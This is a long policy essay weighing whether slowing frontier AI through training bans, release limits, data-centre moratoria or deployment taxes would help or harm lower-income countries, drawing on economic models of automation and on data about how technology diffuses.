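# Would slowing frontier AI help or harm lower-income countries as they adapt to automation?

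## What would be slowed, and the case for and against

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few firms build them, mostly in the United States and China. Each generation can do more office work, such as answering customers, writing software and keeping accounts. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked for that progress to slow or stop. Lower-income countries (here the World Bank's low-income and lower-middle-income groups) build almost none of these models, but their workers compete with them and their clinics and schools could use them.

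Some lower-income countries earn foreign income from business process outsourcing (BPO), meaning customer support, data entry and back-office work for foreign firms. AI now does much of this work, and unemployment benefits and other social insurance cover few of the people who would lose it. Slowing frontier AI might give governments time to build safety nets, skills and other industries. But these countries are also short of doctors, teachers and trained officials, and AI may be the cheapest way to help the ones they have serve more people. A slowdown could deprive them of that help, and it could also make the lead of today's top firms and countries permanent.

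Here, "slowing frontier AI" means any deliberate measure that delays the training or release of more capable models. Such a measure need not affect existing models, and much of the disagreement depends on this distinction.

### Four kinds of slowing

Under a limit or ban on training, a government forbids developers to train models above a certain size or ability, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. This prevents models above the limit from being built but leaves those below it in use.

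A restriction on release allows a developer to train a model but delays its release or withholds it from some customers. In the meantime, the developer can use the model, but its customers and competitors cannot.

Limits on data centres, the warehouses of chips used to train and run models, are less targeted. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, put forward the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the building or upgrading of any site that develops or operates AI models at scale. Because the same chips train new models and run old ones, a moratorium would probably make existing AI scarcer and more expensive too. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws on safety review, on preventing job losses and on sharing the gains with the American people. The bill would also bar the export of computing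 hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The United States itself has no such laws yet, and hardly any lower-income country could meet the condition.

A tax on deployment raises the price of using AI, for instance through a levy on each automated task or on firms that replace staff with software. It does not restrict training, so it slows the frontier only by reducing the revenue that pays for it. But it is the only one of the four options that acts directly on the decision to replace a worker. A US tax on automating customer support would protect call-centre jobs in Manila from models that can already take the calls, while a ban on training would leave those models in use.

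These measures need not come from a legislature. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, lists more options in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), including persuading scientists and funders to stop, getting laboratories to agree on precautions, and restricting the trade in chips.

### Proposals to stop training

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023, set the pattern for later proposals to slow frontier AI. More than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed it, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the firms would not agree to one. The pause, which never happened, would have left GPT-4 and less powerful models in use. In the central passage, which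 Sanders copied into the findings of the data-centre bill, the signatories asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs", without distinguishing between countries that could support the people who lost them and those that could not.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute and several signatories stress that the prohibition would still allow controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, which are the uses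 a poorer country would most want. The statement does not mention poorer countries, and the poll that the institute released with it to measure public support sampled only Americans.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026, is the most detailed proposal. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. After the pause,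 a firm would need a charter to build or sell such systems and final approval before releasing them to the public, so the bill would restrict both training and release.

It is less clear what the Act would leave alone. Casar said it would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, as Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill also outlaws any system with even one "precursor" trait, and bans possessing or deploying one. Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that one of these traits is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. On that reading, the Act would withdraw models already in use, and a hospital in Lagos that relied on one through an American provider would lose it. Schlangen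 opposes the bill, but the sponsors' statements support this reading.

The sponsors' summary doesn't mention poorer countries. The closest statement is Sanders's remark, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from his Senate office, that people throughout the world, as well as Americans, must determine the future of humanity. The Act would still affect poorer countries, because its sponsors want the United States to use international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. For now, the Act is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* for the Associated Press. By November, though, Casar was talking about a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI.

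### The two routes by which AI arrives

AI can take work from a lower-income country without anyone there using it. Suppose a retailer in Ohio pays a firm in the Philippines to answer its customers. When a model becomes good enough, the retailer, or a foreign competitor of the Philippine firm, installs it and the contract shrinks. The decision, the software, the electricity and the engineers are all abroad. The buyer has to rebuild some procedures and wait for a contract to run out, which takes a little time.

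Most benefits of AI depend on local conditions. A tutoring program in a rural school needs power, an internet connection or a device that works offline, a teacher who knows how to use it, material in the right language, and a ministry able to tell whether it helps. When it launched its annual flagship report in August, the World Bank (2026) said gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality threaten to leave developing countries behind. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet.

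This division has exceptions. A local bank can displace its own clerks by adopting software, and a medicine that a foreign laboratory finds with AI can benefit a patient who has never used a computer. Some local uses also don't need good infrastructure, and the World Bank emphasizes small models that run offline on cheap hardware. Still, the asymmetry is real for service exporters, and it is why timing matters.

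### A pause on a timeline

This example, with invented numbers, shows which effects a pause can and cannot delay. In it, displacement reaches a country 2 years after a capability first appears at the frontier, and the local benefit arrives 8 years after it appears. Capability A appears in year 0. Capability B would have appeared in year 1, but a 3-year pause at the frontier delays it to year 4.

| Invented example | Capability appears | Displacement begins | Local benefit begins |
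|---|---|---|---|
| A, already built | year 0 | year 2 | year 8 |
| B, no pause | year 1 | year 3 | year 9 |
| B, 3-year pause | year 4 | year 6 | year 12 |

The pause doesn't affect A. Foreign buyers keep installing it, and local schools and clinics keep slowly learning to use it. For B, the pause delays both the harm and the benefit by 3 years, so the gap between them is still 6 years.

The pause shortens the period when the country bears displacement from both A and B with no benefit from either. That period would run from year 3 to year 8 without the pause, but only from year 6 to year 8 with it. However, the country then has A's benefits without B's for four years instead of one.

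Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on the size of the losses and gains. If B costs the country a constant amount L each year after it arrives and later brings a constant yearly gain G, the pause saves 3 years of L (years 3 to 6) and forfeits 3 years of G (years 9 to 12). The forfeited gains come 6 years later than the avoided losses, so at a discount rate of 5% a year they count for about three-quarters as much. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if G is less than roughly 1.34 (1.05^6) times L. For a country with a large call-centre industry and poor schools, L may well be large enough to justify the pause, but for one that exports no services and lacks doctors, L is close to zero.

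This calculation assumes that the country does nothing with its extra years and that the frontier resumes where it left off. If the country used the time to build a pension scheme or shorten the 8-year lag, as advocates of preparation hope, the result would improve. The frontier may also jump when training resumes, because chips go on getting cheaper during the pause. The campaign group PauseAI addresses this objection in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, quoting Nora Belrose's estimate that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, chips would be about 2.3 times as good for the money after a 3-year pause, and some of the delay would be lost. PauseAI proposes pausing hardware improvements as well.

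Real lags vary by technology and country. How long earlier inventions took to reach poorer countries helps show whether 2 and 8 are roughly right.

### How many jobs AI could do

Economists measure AI's potential effect on work by exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks AI could technically perform or assist. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses, because employers may find the software too expensive, customers may dislike it, or the law may forbid it, and some exposed workers become more productive.

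The World Bank estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. The share of jobs at risk in poorer economies is thus less than a third of that in richer ones, while the share that could benefit is nearly as large, mainly because more people in poorer economies farm, build or trade in person.

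The foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives different numbers for the first comparison, with less than a tenth of jobs open to automation in developing economies and more than a third in rich ones. It must use a different measure, since a third is far above the 14.2% for rich countries. Adding the automated and boosted shares together does not explain the difference, because that gives 20.7% for developing countries, well over a tenth. The foreword's share of jobs that AI would enhance, one in six, does match the 16.2%. A likely explanation is that the foreword's automation figures count AI in general, while the others count only generative AI, but the foreword gives no definition that would confirm this. The lower pair of automation figures has a stated scope, and both pairs put the risk in rich countries at three times the risk in poorer ones or more.

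A national share is also a poor guide for countries that export services, because an average of 4.5% can hide a capital city where a large part of the formal, well-paid jobs are exposed. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, concedes in the foreword that call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services are threatened, and calls them a promising route into the middle class.

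### Time to prepare

The case for slowing frontier AI to allow more preparation is that a poorer country's government cannot control when foreign buyers automate. It can only prepare, which takes time because it means building a register of informal workers, a benefit system that pays on time, technical colleges, and an export industry to replace the one that shrinks. Better AI models do not speed up this work. If capabilities advance faster than institutions can grow, each wave of automation will arrive while the country is still dealing with the previous one, and only slower frontier development would change that.

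David Dodwell, who runs a trade-policy consultancy, comes nearest to saying this in print. In his South China Morning Post column *AI's looming impact on jobs warrants some brakes on development*, Dodwell (2026) compares AI with medicines, which cannot be sold without thorough testing, and wants globally agreed rules. He accepts that technology has usually created more jobs than it destroyed, and cites the World Economic Forum's estimate that 170 million new jobs will be created by 2030 and 92 million displaced. But a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide would do little to help a country that loses jobs if the new ones appear elsewhere.

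Contributors to online forums on AI risk policy have made a related argument, that defences built in rich countries will not protect poor ones because they depend on trusted institutions and technical staff that take a long time to develop. They worry more about cyberattacks, disinformation and armed groups than about employment, but their argument would still count in favour of delay.

### The cost of waiting

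Gill argues for haste. He sees AI as a lifeline for developing economies when development progress is at a 75-year low, and he thinks "defensiveness or passivity" in earlier technological revolutions cost too much. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. He expects even the worst case to raise growth in developing economies above its recent rate. The moral argument rests mainly on scarcity, since a poor patient who waits three years for a better diagnostic tool may have no doctor in the meantime, while a rich patient does.

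Grace's essay cites the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, as evidence that societies often restrain valuable technologies. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example supports that claim, but it also works against the essay's purpose by showing that restraint can badly harm people who had no say in it.

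Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill also cite AI's benefits, but for different people. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected in an ITIF (2026) statement that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for American families. On the forums, opponents of a long pause also list lost growth and delayed cures among its main harms.

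Gill, though, urges fast adoption and does not discuss a pause at the frontier. He says that developing countries need neither large models nor big data centres to benefit, and that the first gains will come from small, off-the-shelf tools. If he is right, a pause that spared existing models would do these countries little harm for some years, because their bottleneck is electricity and skills. The delayed-benefits argument is stronger over a longer period, since small models tend to improve when large ones do, and languages with little written material may need the more capable models most. It would also apply in full if a law like the Act turned out to cover the models that people already use.

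### Who stays ahead

The entrenchment argument is that slowing frontier AI would lock in the power of the countries and firms already ahead. A ban on training above 10^25 operations would have no immediate effect on a country that has never trained such a model, but would prevent it from training one later. Firms that built large models before the ban would keep them, along with their customers and data. Licences and charters favour companies that can afford lawyers. Enforcement would depend on controlling chips, and PauseAI thinks a pause is enforceable partly because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control their supply. The countries policing the pause would therefore largely be the ones already ahead. Sanders's data-centre bill, which includes an export bar, shows how easily a measure meant for American firms could shut out everyone else.

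The World Bank states several premises of this argument but does not draw its conclusion. It reports that a few countries and companies build the most advanced systems, that the share of notable new models with open access has fallen steadily since 2020, and that poorer countries may have to choose between rival systems controlled by the strongest states. It recommends buying from several suppliers and making the parts interchangeable.

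Some supporters of a pause have the opposite fear. PauseAI lists as a risk of its own proposal that a large number of companies might catch up with the leaders. Both fears can be right, because followers could reach the limit while the leaders stand still, but the rules would keep them from overtaking. Rapid development concentrates power as well. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the 2025 statement argues that unless superintelligence is governed by a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not everyone will share the gains. For a poorer country, the comparison is therefore between a lead that the rules preserve and one that grows without them. Much depends on whether models below the limit can still be downloaded and adapted.

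### What advocates of a pause have in mind

Most people who want to slow AI are worried about catastrophe. Sanders and Casar warn of losing control of machines and of new biological weapons, and Grace warns of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute mentions economic displacement, but its list of dangers also ends with catastrophe. PauseAI discusses more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development and the loss of AI's benefits, but never considers how a pause would affect poorer countries.

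The reason for a pause determines its length. The 2023 signatories asked for at least six months, which is too short to set up a benefit system anywhere. The Act's pause would last until a new American department had staff and rules. PauseAI's would last until there was broad agreement that developers knew how to build frontier AI safely, which might take decades or never happen. PauseAI would also enforce its pause by treaty, with sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. Announced lengths don't always hold. Germany declared a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 and ended up closing its reactors. A finance ministry deciding whether to start a pension fund or a retraining scheme would have to guess how long the pause would last.

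## Economic models in which slower automation helps workers

Some economists have studied the preparation argument with formal models. They ask whether firms, without intervention, automate faster than is good for the economy, and several conclude that a government should slow automation for a decade or two. Most have the United States in mind, and they recommend taxing the use of machines, not limiting their invention.

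### Why firms may automate too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models an economy with two occupations. Firms can automate one, say processing invoices, but not the other. Automation lowers the wage in the first and raises it in the second, because production requires both kinds of work. Displaced workers want to switch, but openings come at random, some workers spend months unemployed or retraining, and all who switch permanently lose some of their skill. Their income therefore drops at first and later partly recovers.

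Displaced workers who expect to earn more in a few years want to borrow now, but lenders seldom lend to people without a job, so these workers cut their spending instead. A firm compares the costs and gains of automation using the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who can save and borrow freely. A displaced worker who cannot borrow would give up a lot of later income for a little money today. The firm ignores this, so it puts too little weight on the early years of the transition, when automation hurts these workers most.

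Suppose a government cuts automation slightly, and also discourages some displaced workers from switching, so that wages in the other occupation hold up and nobody there loses. Displaced workers come out ahead if

$$\int_0^{T} e^{-\rho t}\left[\frac{u'(c^A_t)}{u'(c^A_T)}-\frac{u'(c^N_t)}{u'(c^N_T)}\right]\left(\delta\alpha\,\frac{\partial c^A_t}{\partial \alpha}\right)dt>0$$

Here A marks displaced workers, N marks the others, and c is what they consume in year t. u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption, which is high for people who have little. T is the date when displaced workers stop switching, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The last bracket is the extra consumption displaced workers get when the government reduces automation (α) by a small amount.

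In words, displaced workers must value early money, relative to later money, more than everyone else does, and slower automation must give them more money in the early years. If displaced workers can borrow freely, the square bracket is zero and the case for intervening on these grounds disappears. It also disappears if they can switch at once or can never switch, since their loss is then permanent and they have no recovery to borrow against. Some simulations of AI's economic effects therefore leave the problem out. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, workers move freely between tasks by default and don't move at all in the alternative.

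### One displaced worker

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk earns 100 a year processing invoices. She has no savings or unemployment benefit and cannot borrow. Software could do her work for 30 a year. Another firm will have a job for her at the start of year 3 that pays 90 a year. Until then, she could live on odd jobs that pay 40 a year. Under fast automation, her employer installs the software now, while under slow automation, a tax makes it unprofitable until year 3.

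| Per year | Fast automation | Slow automation |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's income, years 1 and 2 | 40 | 100 |
| Employer's saving, years 1 and 2 | 70 | 0 |
| The two together | 110 | 100 |
| Clerk's income from year 3 | 90 | 90 |

Each year of waiting costs the economy 10 in output, because the clerk could be doing odd jobs worth 40 while software costing 30 did her current work. Economists often assume that each doubling of income is worth the same to a person. Under that assumption, having 100 instead of 40 for a year is worth as much to the clerk as about 82 spread over the later years when she earns 90. The employer gives up only 70 by waiting, so both would gain if she promised the employer 75 out of her later wages for each year of delay. But that would be a loan, and nobody will lend to her. If she could borrow, she would value the extra 60 a year at roughly 60, less than the 70 the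 employer gives up, and the employer ought to install the software at once.

The answer depends on the numbers. If the software cost only 10 a year, the employer would lose 90 by waiting, and the delay would no longer be worth it. If odd jobs paid 35 instead of 40, a year of delay would be worth about 94 to the clerk, not 82. The start date of the clerk's new job matters most. If she started looking for work only after losing her job, the delay would just move her two years of low income to years 3 and 4.

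### How large the gain is

Beraja and Zorzi fit a richer version of their model to the American economy since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, and the best policy extends this to 22. The policy is a tax that starts at about 5% of investment in automation, rises to around 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. It was 4% in their 2022 working paper of the same title, so the finding that slowing automation helps overall is more reliable than the estimate of how much it helps.

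The gain is small partly because Americans already have some protection. In the model, unemployed workers receive 40% of their previous pay. Still, helping displaced workers as much as the tax does through wage supplements would cost the government about $19,000 per worker on average, or $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the existing program for workers who lose jobs to trade.

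In a newer model, Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026), the bottleneck is training rather than credit. The model holds the final amount of automation fixed and varies only its speed. Instructors and training places are limited, so when many people lose their jobs at once, the queue for retraining lengthens and some leave the labour force for good. This happens to 8% of displaced workers if adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and to 26% if it takes 4.4 years. Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. It matches the slower path on welfare if full adoption raises labour productivity by 7.2%, and on market output if the increase is 12%.

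These thresholds matter for AI because forecasts of its effect on productivity differ widely. In this model, the slower path is better if AI raises productivity by 3%, and the faster path is better if it raises productivity by 30%, even with three times as many people dropping out.

### Taxing a technology or slowing its progress

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, treat these as separate policies, which is useful because most proposals to slow AI are about progress and not about taxes. In their model each type of job is an island. On some islands a machine arrives that can do the work, gets cheaper every year and drags the local wage down with it. Workers leave for other islands at a slow, steady rate. The best tax on the machine in year t is

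$$\tau_t=\sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar\chi_t}-1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right)$$

For each island x, ℓw is the wage bill and m is total spending on the machine. The ratio χ/χ̄ is the value to society of giving one more unit of income to a worker on that island, divided by the average for all workers. The last bracket measures how much wages there fall as use of the machine (k) increases. So the tax should be high when many workers are still stuck there, when they are much worse off than everyone else, and when the machine lowers their wages a lot. The tax falls to zero as they leave.

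Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to routine American jobs in offices, sales, factories and transport, where only 2.7% of affected workers moved into other work each year. The best tax on automation is 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 and then falls, reaching 1% by 2020 in the version with the quickest phase-out. The tax turns a loss for affected workers, equivalent to 1–3% of their consumption, into a small gain. If workers can save and borrow, the best policy blocks automation completely for about five years so that they can save before their wages fall. This is close to the pure form of the preparation argument, though it relies on workers knowing and believing the date when automation will be allowed.

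They also estimate that welfare would have been 0.42% lower if the technology itself had improved 50% more slowly towards the same end point, with no tax. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress makes every use more expensive, including the most valuable, and raises no revenue. With the right tax already in place, faster progress is always better in this model. Without that tax, slower progress could be better if displaced workers are far poorer than others and slow to move, and if most of the improvement arrives early.

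Their one case from a developing country is Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years after 1990. Wages fell in the industries it had protected, and only about 3% of their workers left each year. By their calculation, a quarter of the original protection should still have been in place in 2000, and the sudden cut would have made sense only if about 20% of the affected workers had moved each year. So workers can be slow to change jobs outside the United States too. But the Colombian government moved quickly because it feared that firms would not believe in a gradual reform and that opponents would stop it halfway.

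### When the workers and the machines are in different countries

In all these models the winners and losers live under one government. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, put them in different countries. In their model, a poor country owns only labour and sells labour-intensive goods to rich countries, which combine them with capital to make everything people consume. World output is Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The poor country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) equal the wage, (1−α)Y/L.

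Labour-saving AI raises α. World output grows, but labour's share of it shrinks, and the poor country loses overall if the world's capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)) in the model's units, which is about 4.7 when α is 0.35. If capital per worker is 2 and AI raises α from 0.35 to 0.40, world output rises by 3.5%, but the price of the poor country's exports falls by 4.4%, and its whole income falls with it. A rich country could tax its winners to compensate its losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no existing institution could do this across borders.

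Workers' losses from automation may fade in the long run. More productive capital attracts more investment, which raises wages again. Workers end up better off if capital and labour are the only inputs that matter, but if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take the gains and workers can lose permanently.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an IMF working paper, adds the movement of capital between a rich region and a poor one. Income per head in the rich region starts out 15 times higher. The paper uses "robots" to mean every technology that replaces labour, including AI. Robots are most profitable where wages are high, so the rich region already uses more of them and gains more when their productivity doubles. Savings then flow out of the poor region to pay for the rich region's new robots and the equipment that goes with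 them. If robots replace workers easily, the poor region's output falls for some years and its wages drop further than the rich region's.

In the long run the poor region's output recovers and its savers earn interest on their foreign investments, but dismissed workers who have no such investments don't receive that income. Closing the border to capital prevents most of the damage but also most of the later gain. When the model includes skilled workers and a second good, the poor region's terms of trade worsen and its output can fall permanently.

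Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) reach a milder conclusion in a more recent IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*. They find that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow at once, while emerging and developing economies adopt it later and at first face a higher cost of capital. They expect the gap between countries to be temporary, though it could last a long time.

These papers describe how labour-saving technology affects poor countries, but their results are not recommendations to slow it. Where the damage is temporary, more gradual AI progress would probably reduce it, because investment could keep pace and wages would fall less. But a pause would only postpone damage that is permanent, as it can be in the two-good version of the IMF model.

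### From a tax at home to a pause abroad

The tax these economists recommend is closest to a tax on deployment, while a ban on training resembles the slower progress that lowered welfare in Lehr and Restrepo's calculation.

If the clerk works in Manila and her employer is in Ohio, the employer's saving of 70 a year stays in the United States, and the Philippines loses 60 a year with nothing to offset it. For the two countries together, delay is still worth more than it costs (82 against 70), but no government makes decisions for both countries together. The Philippine government would want the delay but can't tax software in Ohio. The American government could tax it, but it answers to its own voters, so any help for Filipino workers would be a side effect.

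Displaced workers also spend less as customers, which adds to the mismatch. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm keeps the whole saving from a dismissal but bears only part of the lost sales, so every firm automates too much and voluntary agreements to limit automation fail. When an American firm dismisses a worker abroad, the lost sales fall mostly on shops and landlords in her city, so the firm has even less reason to hold back.

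Within a poor country, weak credit and limited insurance strengthen the case for slowing automation. When Beraja and Zorzi lower household savings in their model of the US economy, the gain from slowing automation rises from 0.20% to 0.24%. Lower-income countries, where few workers have unemployment insurance, are far outside the range they test, so the gain per displaced worker could be much larger. The case is weaker for AI that handles language, which Beraja and Zorzi note tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily, probably including some call-centre staff. It is also weaker where displaced workers have few other jobs to move into.

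If a country has no other jobs for its displaced clerks, slower automation lets them earn wages for longer but doesn't improve their prospects afterwards. Levy Yeyati similarly finds that as training capacity shrinks, the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption first rises from 3.4% to 9.0%, then falls to 7.6%, because with very few training places many workers leave the workforce even when automation is slow. In that model they go onto disability benefits or retire. In a poor country most would instead go into informal work, where they would still produce something but might be worse off.

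A drawback of delay is lost productivity, and for a poor country that loss could be larger than in any of these models. The models of Beraja and Zorzi and of Lehr and Restrepo cover only machines that replace workers. An AI tutor in a school that can't find a maths teacher replaces nobody. A tax on automation can exempt the tutor, but a halt to training more capable models would delay improvements to the tutor as well as to software for automating invoice processing.

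## How long new technology takes to reach poorer countries

A pause in frontier AI does less harm to a poorer country if the benefits it delays were years away anyway. Economists have measured how long earlier inventions, from cotton spindles to the internet, took to spread. They distinguish the diffusion lag, the time between a technology's first appearance anywhere and its use in a given country, from the intensity of use, how much of it the country uses after it arrives.

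### How to date an arrival

The simplest method is to find when a country reached a level of use that the United States had reached earlier. Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* But that figure mixes a late start with low use. To separate them, economists fit a curve to each country's records:

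$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t-\tau-D)$$

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology the country uses in year t (for example, tonnes of steel or number of computers), τ is the year of invention and D is the lag. Because of the logarithm on the right, use grows fast just after the technology arrives and more slowly later.

Suppose a machine invented in 1900 reached Chile in 1910 and Bolivia in 1940. In 1950, the logarithm of the years since arrival is rising by 1/40 a year in Chile and 1/10 a year in Bolivia, so this part of the growth is four times as fast in Bolivia. An economist with records only from around 1950 can use that difference to infer the 30-year gap between the two arrivals. Richer countries buy more of most things, so the economist has to adjust for income before using the height of the curve, a, to measure intensity of use.

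The method fails when a country's records of a technology start after the early growth in its use has ended. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, could use only 65% of their estimates, and Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of theirs.

### Shorter lags and lower use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet.

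They also estimated how the lag and the intensity of use changed with the date of invention. The table gives their trend-line values for 17 rich "Western" countries, including Japan, and for all the others.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Use in other countries, relative to Western use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
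| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

An invention from 1980 reached non-Western countries only about 4 years after Western ones, but relative to income, non-Western countries went on to use about a quarter as much of it. The trend in use explains only 11% of the variation across countries and technologies. The non-Western group includes South Korea and its fast-growing neighbours, so lower-income countries alone probably did worse.

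Low use of new technologies now matters more for income than their late arrival. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, it reproduced three-quarters of the widening in the income gap between the two groups, whose income ratio rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. Late arrival explains a significant part of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low use explains the widening in the twentieth.

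Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag is 41 years, and developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For mobile networks, the figure ranges from 98% for 3G to 135% for 4G. However, they measured mobile networks by how many people live within range of a signal, and someone within range may have no phone or no money for data. The older data measure equipment or use for mobile phones, personal computers and the internet, and developing economies reach half the advanced level or less. I take the mobile results as evidence that poorer countries can quickly build the networks AI needs, but not that they use them as much as rich countries do.

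### Generative AI since 2022

Generative AI reached most countries with almost no lag. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within a month the American share had fallen to about 25%, according to Fink and colleagues. Countries differ instead in how many people use the technology.

In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, the World Bank found. The figure was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Because these are shares of internet users, lack of internet access does not explain the differences. The kind of work people do explains only some of them. The share of jobs that AI could do or assist is 3 times as high in rich countries as in low-income ones, but an internet user in a rich country was 36 times as likely to use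 ChatGPT. The data may count people with several devices more than once, which would inflate the rich countries' figure, and they miss most use in China.

Microsoft has more recent estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI products in general. In the first half of 2025, the share was 22.9% in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South, according to Microsoft (2026). By the first quarter of 2026, the shares were 27.5% and 15.4%, according to a later report from Microsoft (2026), so the gap had grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points. The figures for poorer countries are the least certain. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), some countries have too little data and get a regional average instead, and the estimates leave out AI features inside other software.

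By contrast, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the adoption gap is closing, based on a ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person. But a country can climb a ranking while the leaders pull further ahead, and the three biggest climbers, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, are not lower-income countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al.) also found faster growth in lower-income countries up to July 2025, but the gap can still widen when poorer countries grow faster. If use doubles from 1% to 2% in a poor country and rises from 25% to 30% in a rich one, the gap widens from 24 to 28 points.

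### What firms do with it

The World Bank also surveyed about 4,200 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. It asked about chatbots and about AI agents and automated workflows, which carry out tasks with less human involvement.

| Share of firms using AI, 2026 | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
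| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated workflows, firms with 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automated workflows, firms with 20 or more | 42% | 14% |
| Agents or automated workflows, all firms | 24% | 10% |

Small firms' adoption rates are fairly close to those in the United States, and firms in Kenya and Nigeria report rates similar to American ones. The gaps are large among bigger firms, especially in automation, where the American share is three times as high. This resembles the older pattern, in which new technology arrives quickly but is little used.

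The survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers, so it leaves out most of the workforce in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Almost 90% of workers there are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed.

Firms with better management, more innovation and export customers were more likely to use AI, and more likely to use it in complex ways. Those advantages take time to build. *Making AI work*, a June 2026 World Bank blog post, notes that electricity took 40 years to show up in productivity data because factories had to reorganize completely to benefit from it.

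### Projections for 2035

The World Bank projects how many jobs in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could affect them. In its moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations that AI cannot yet help with become exposed each year, and 25% of jobs are exposed by 2035. In its advanced scenario, AI also learns manual work, so the rate rises to 10% a year and more than 50% of jobs are exposed.

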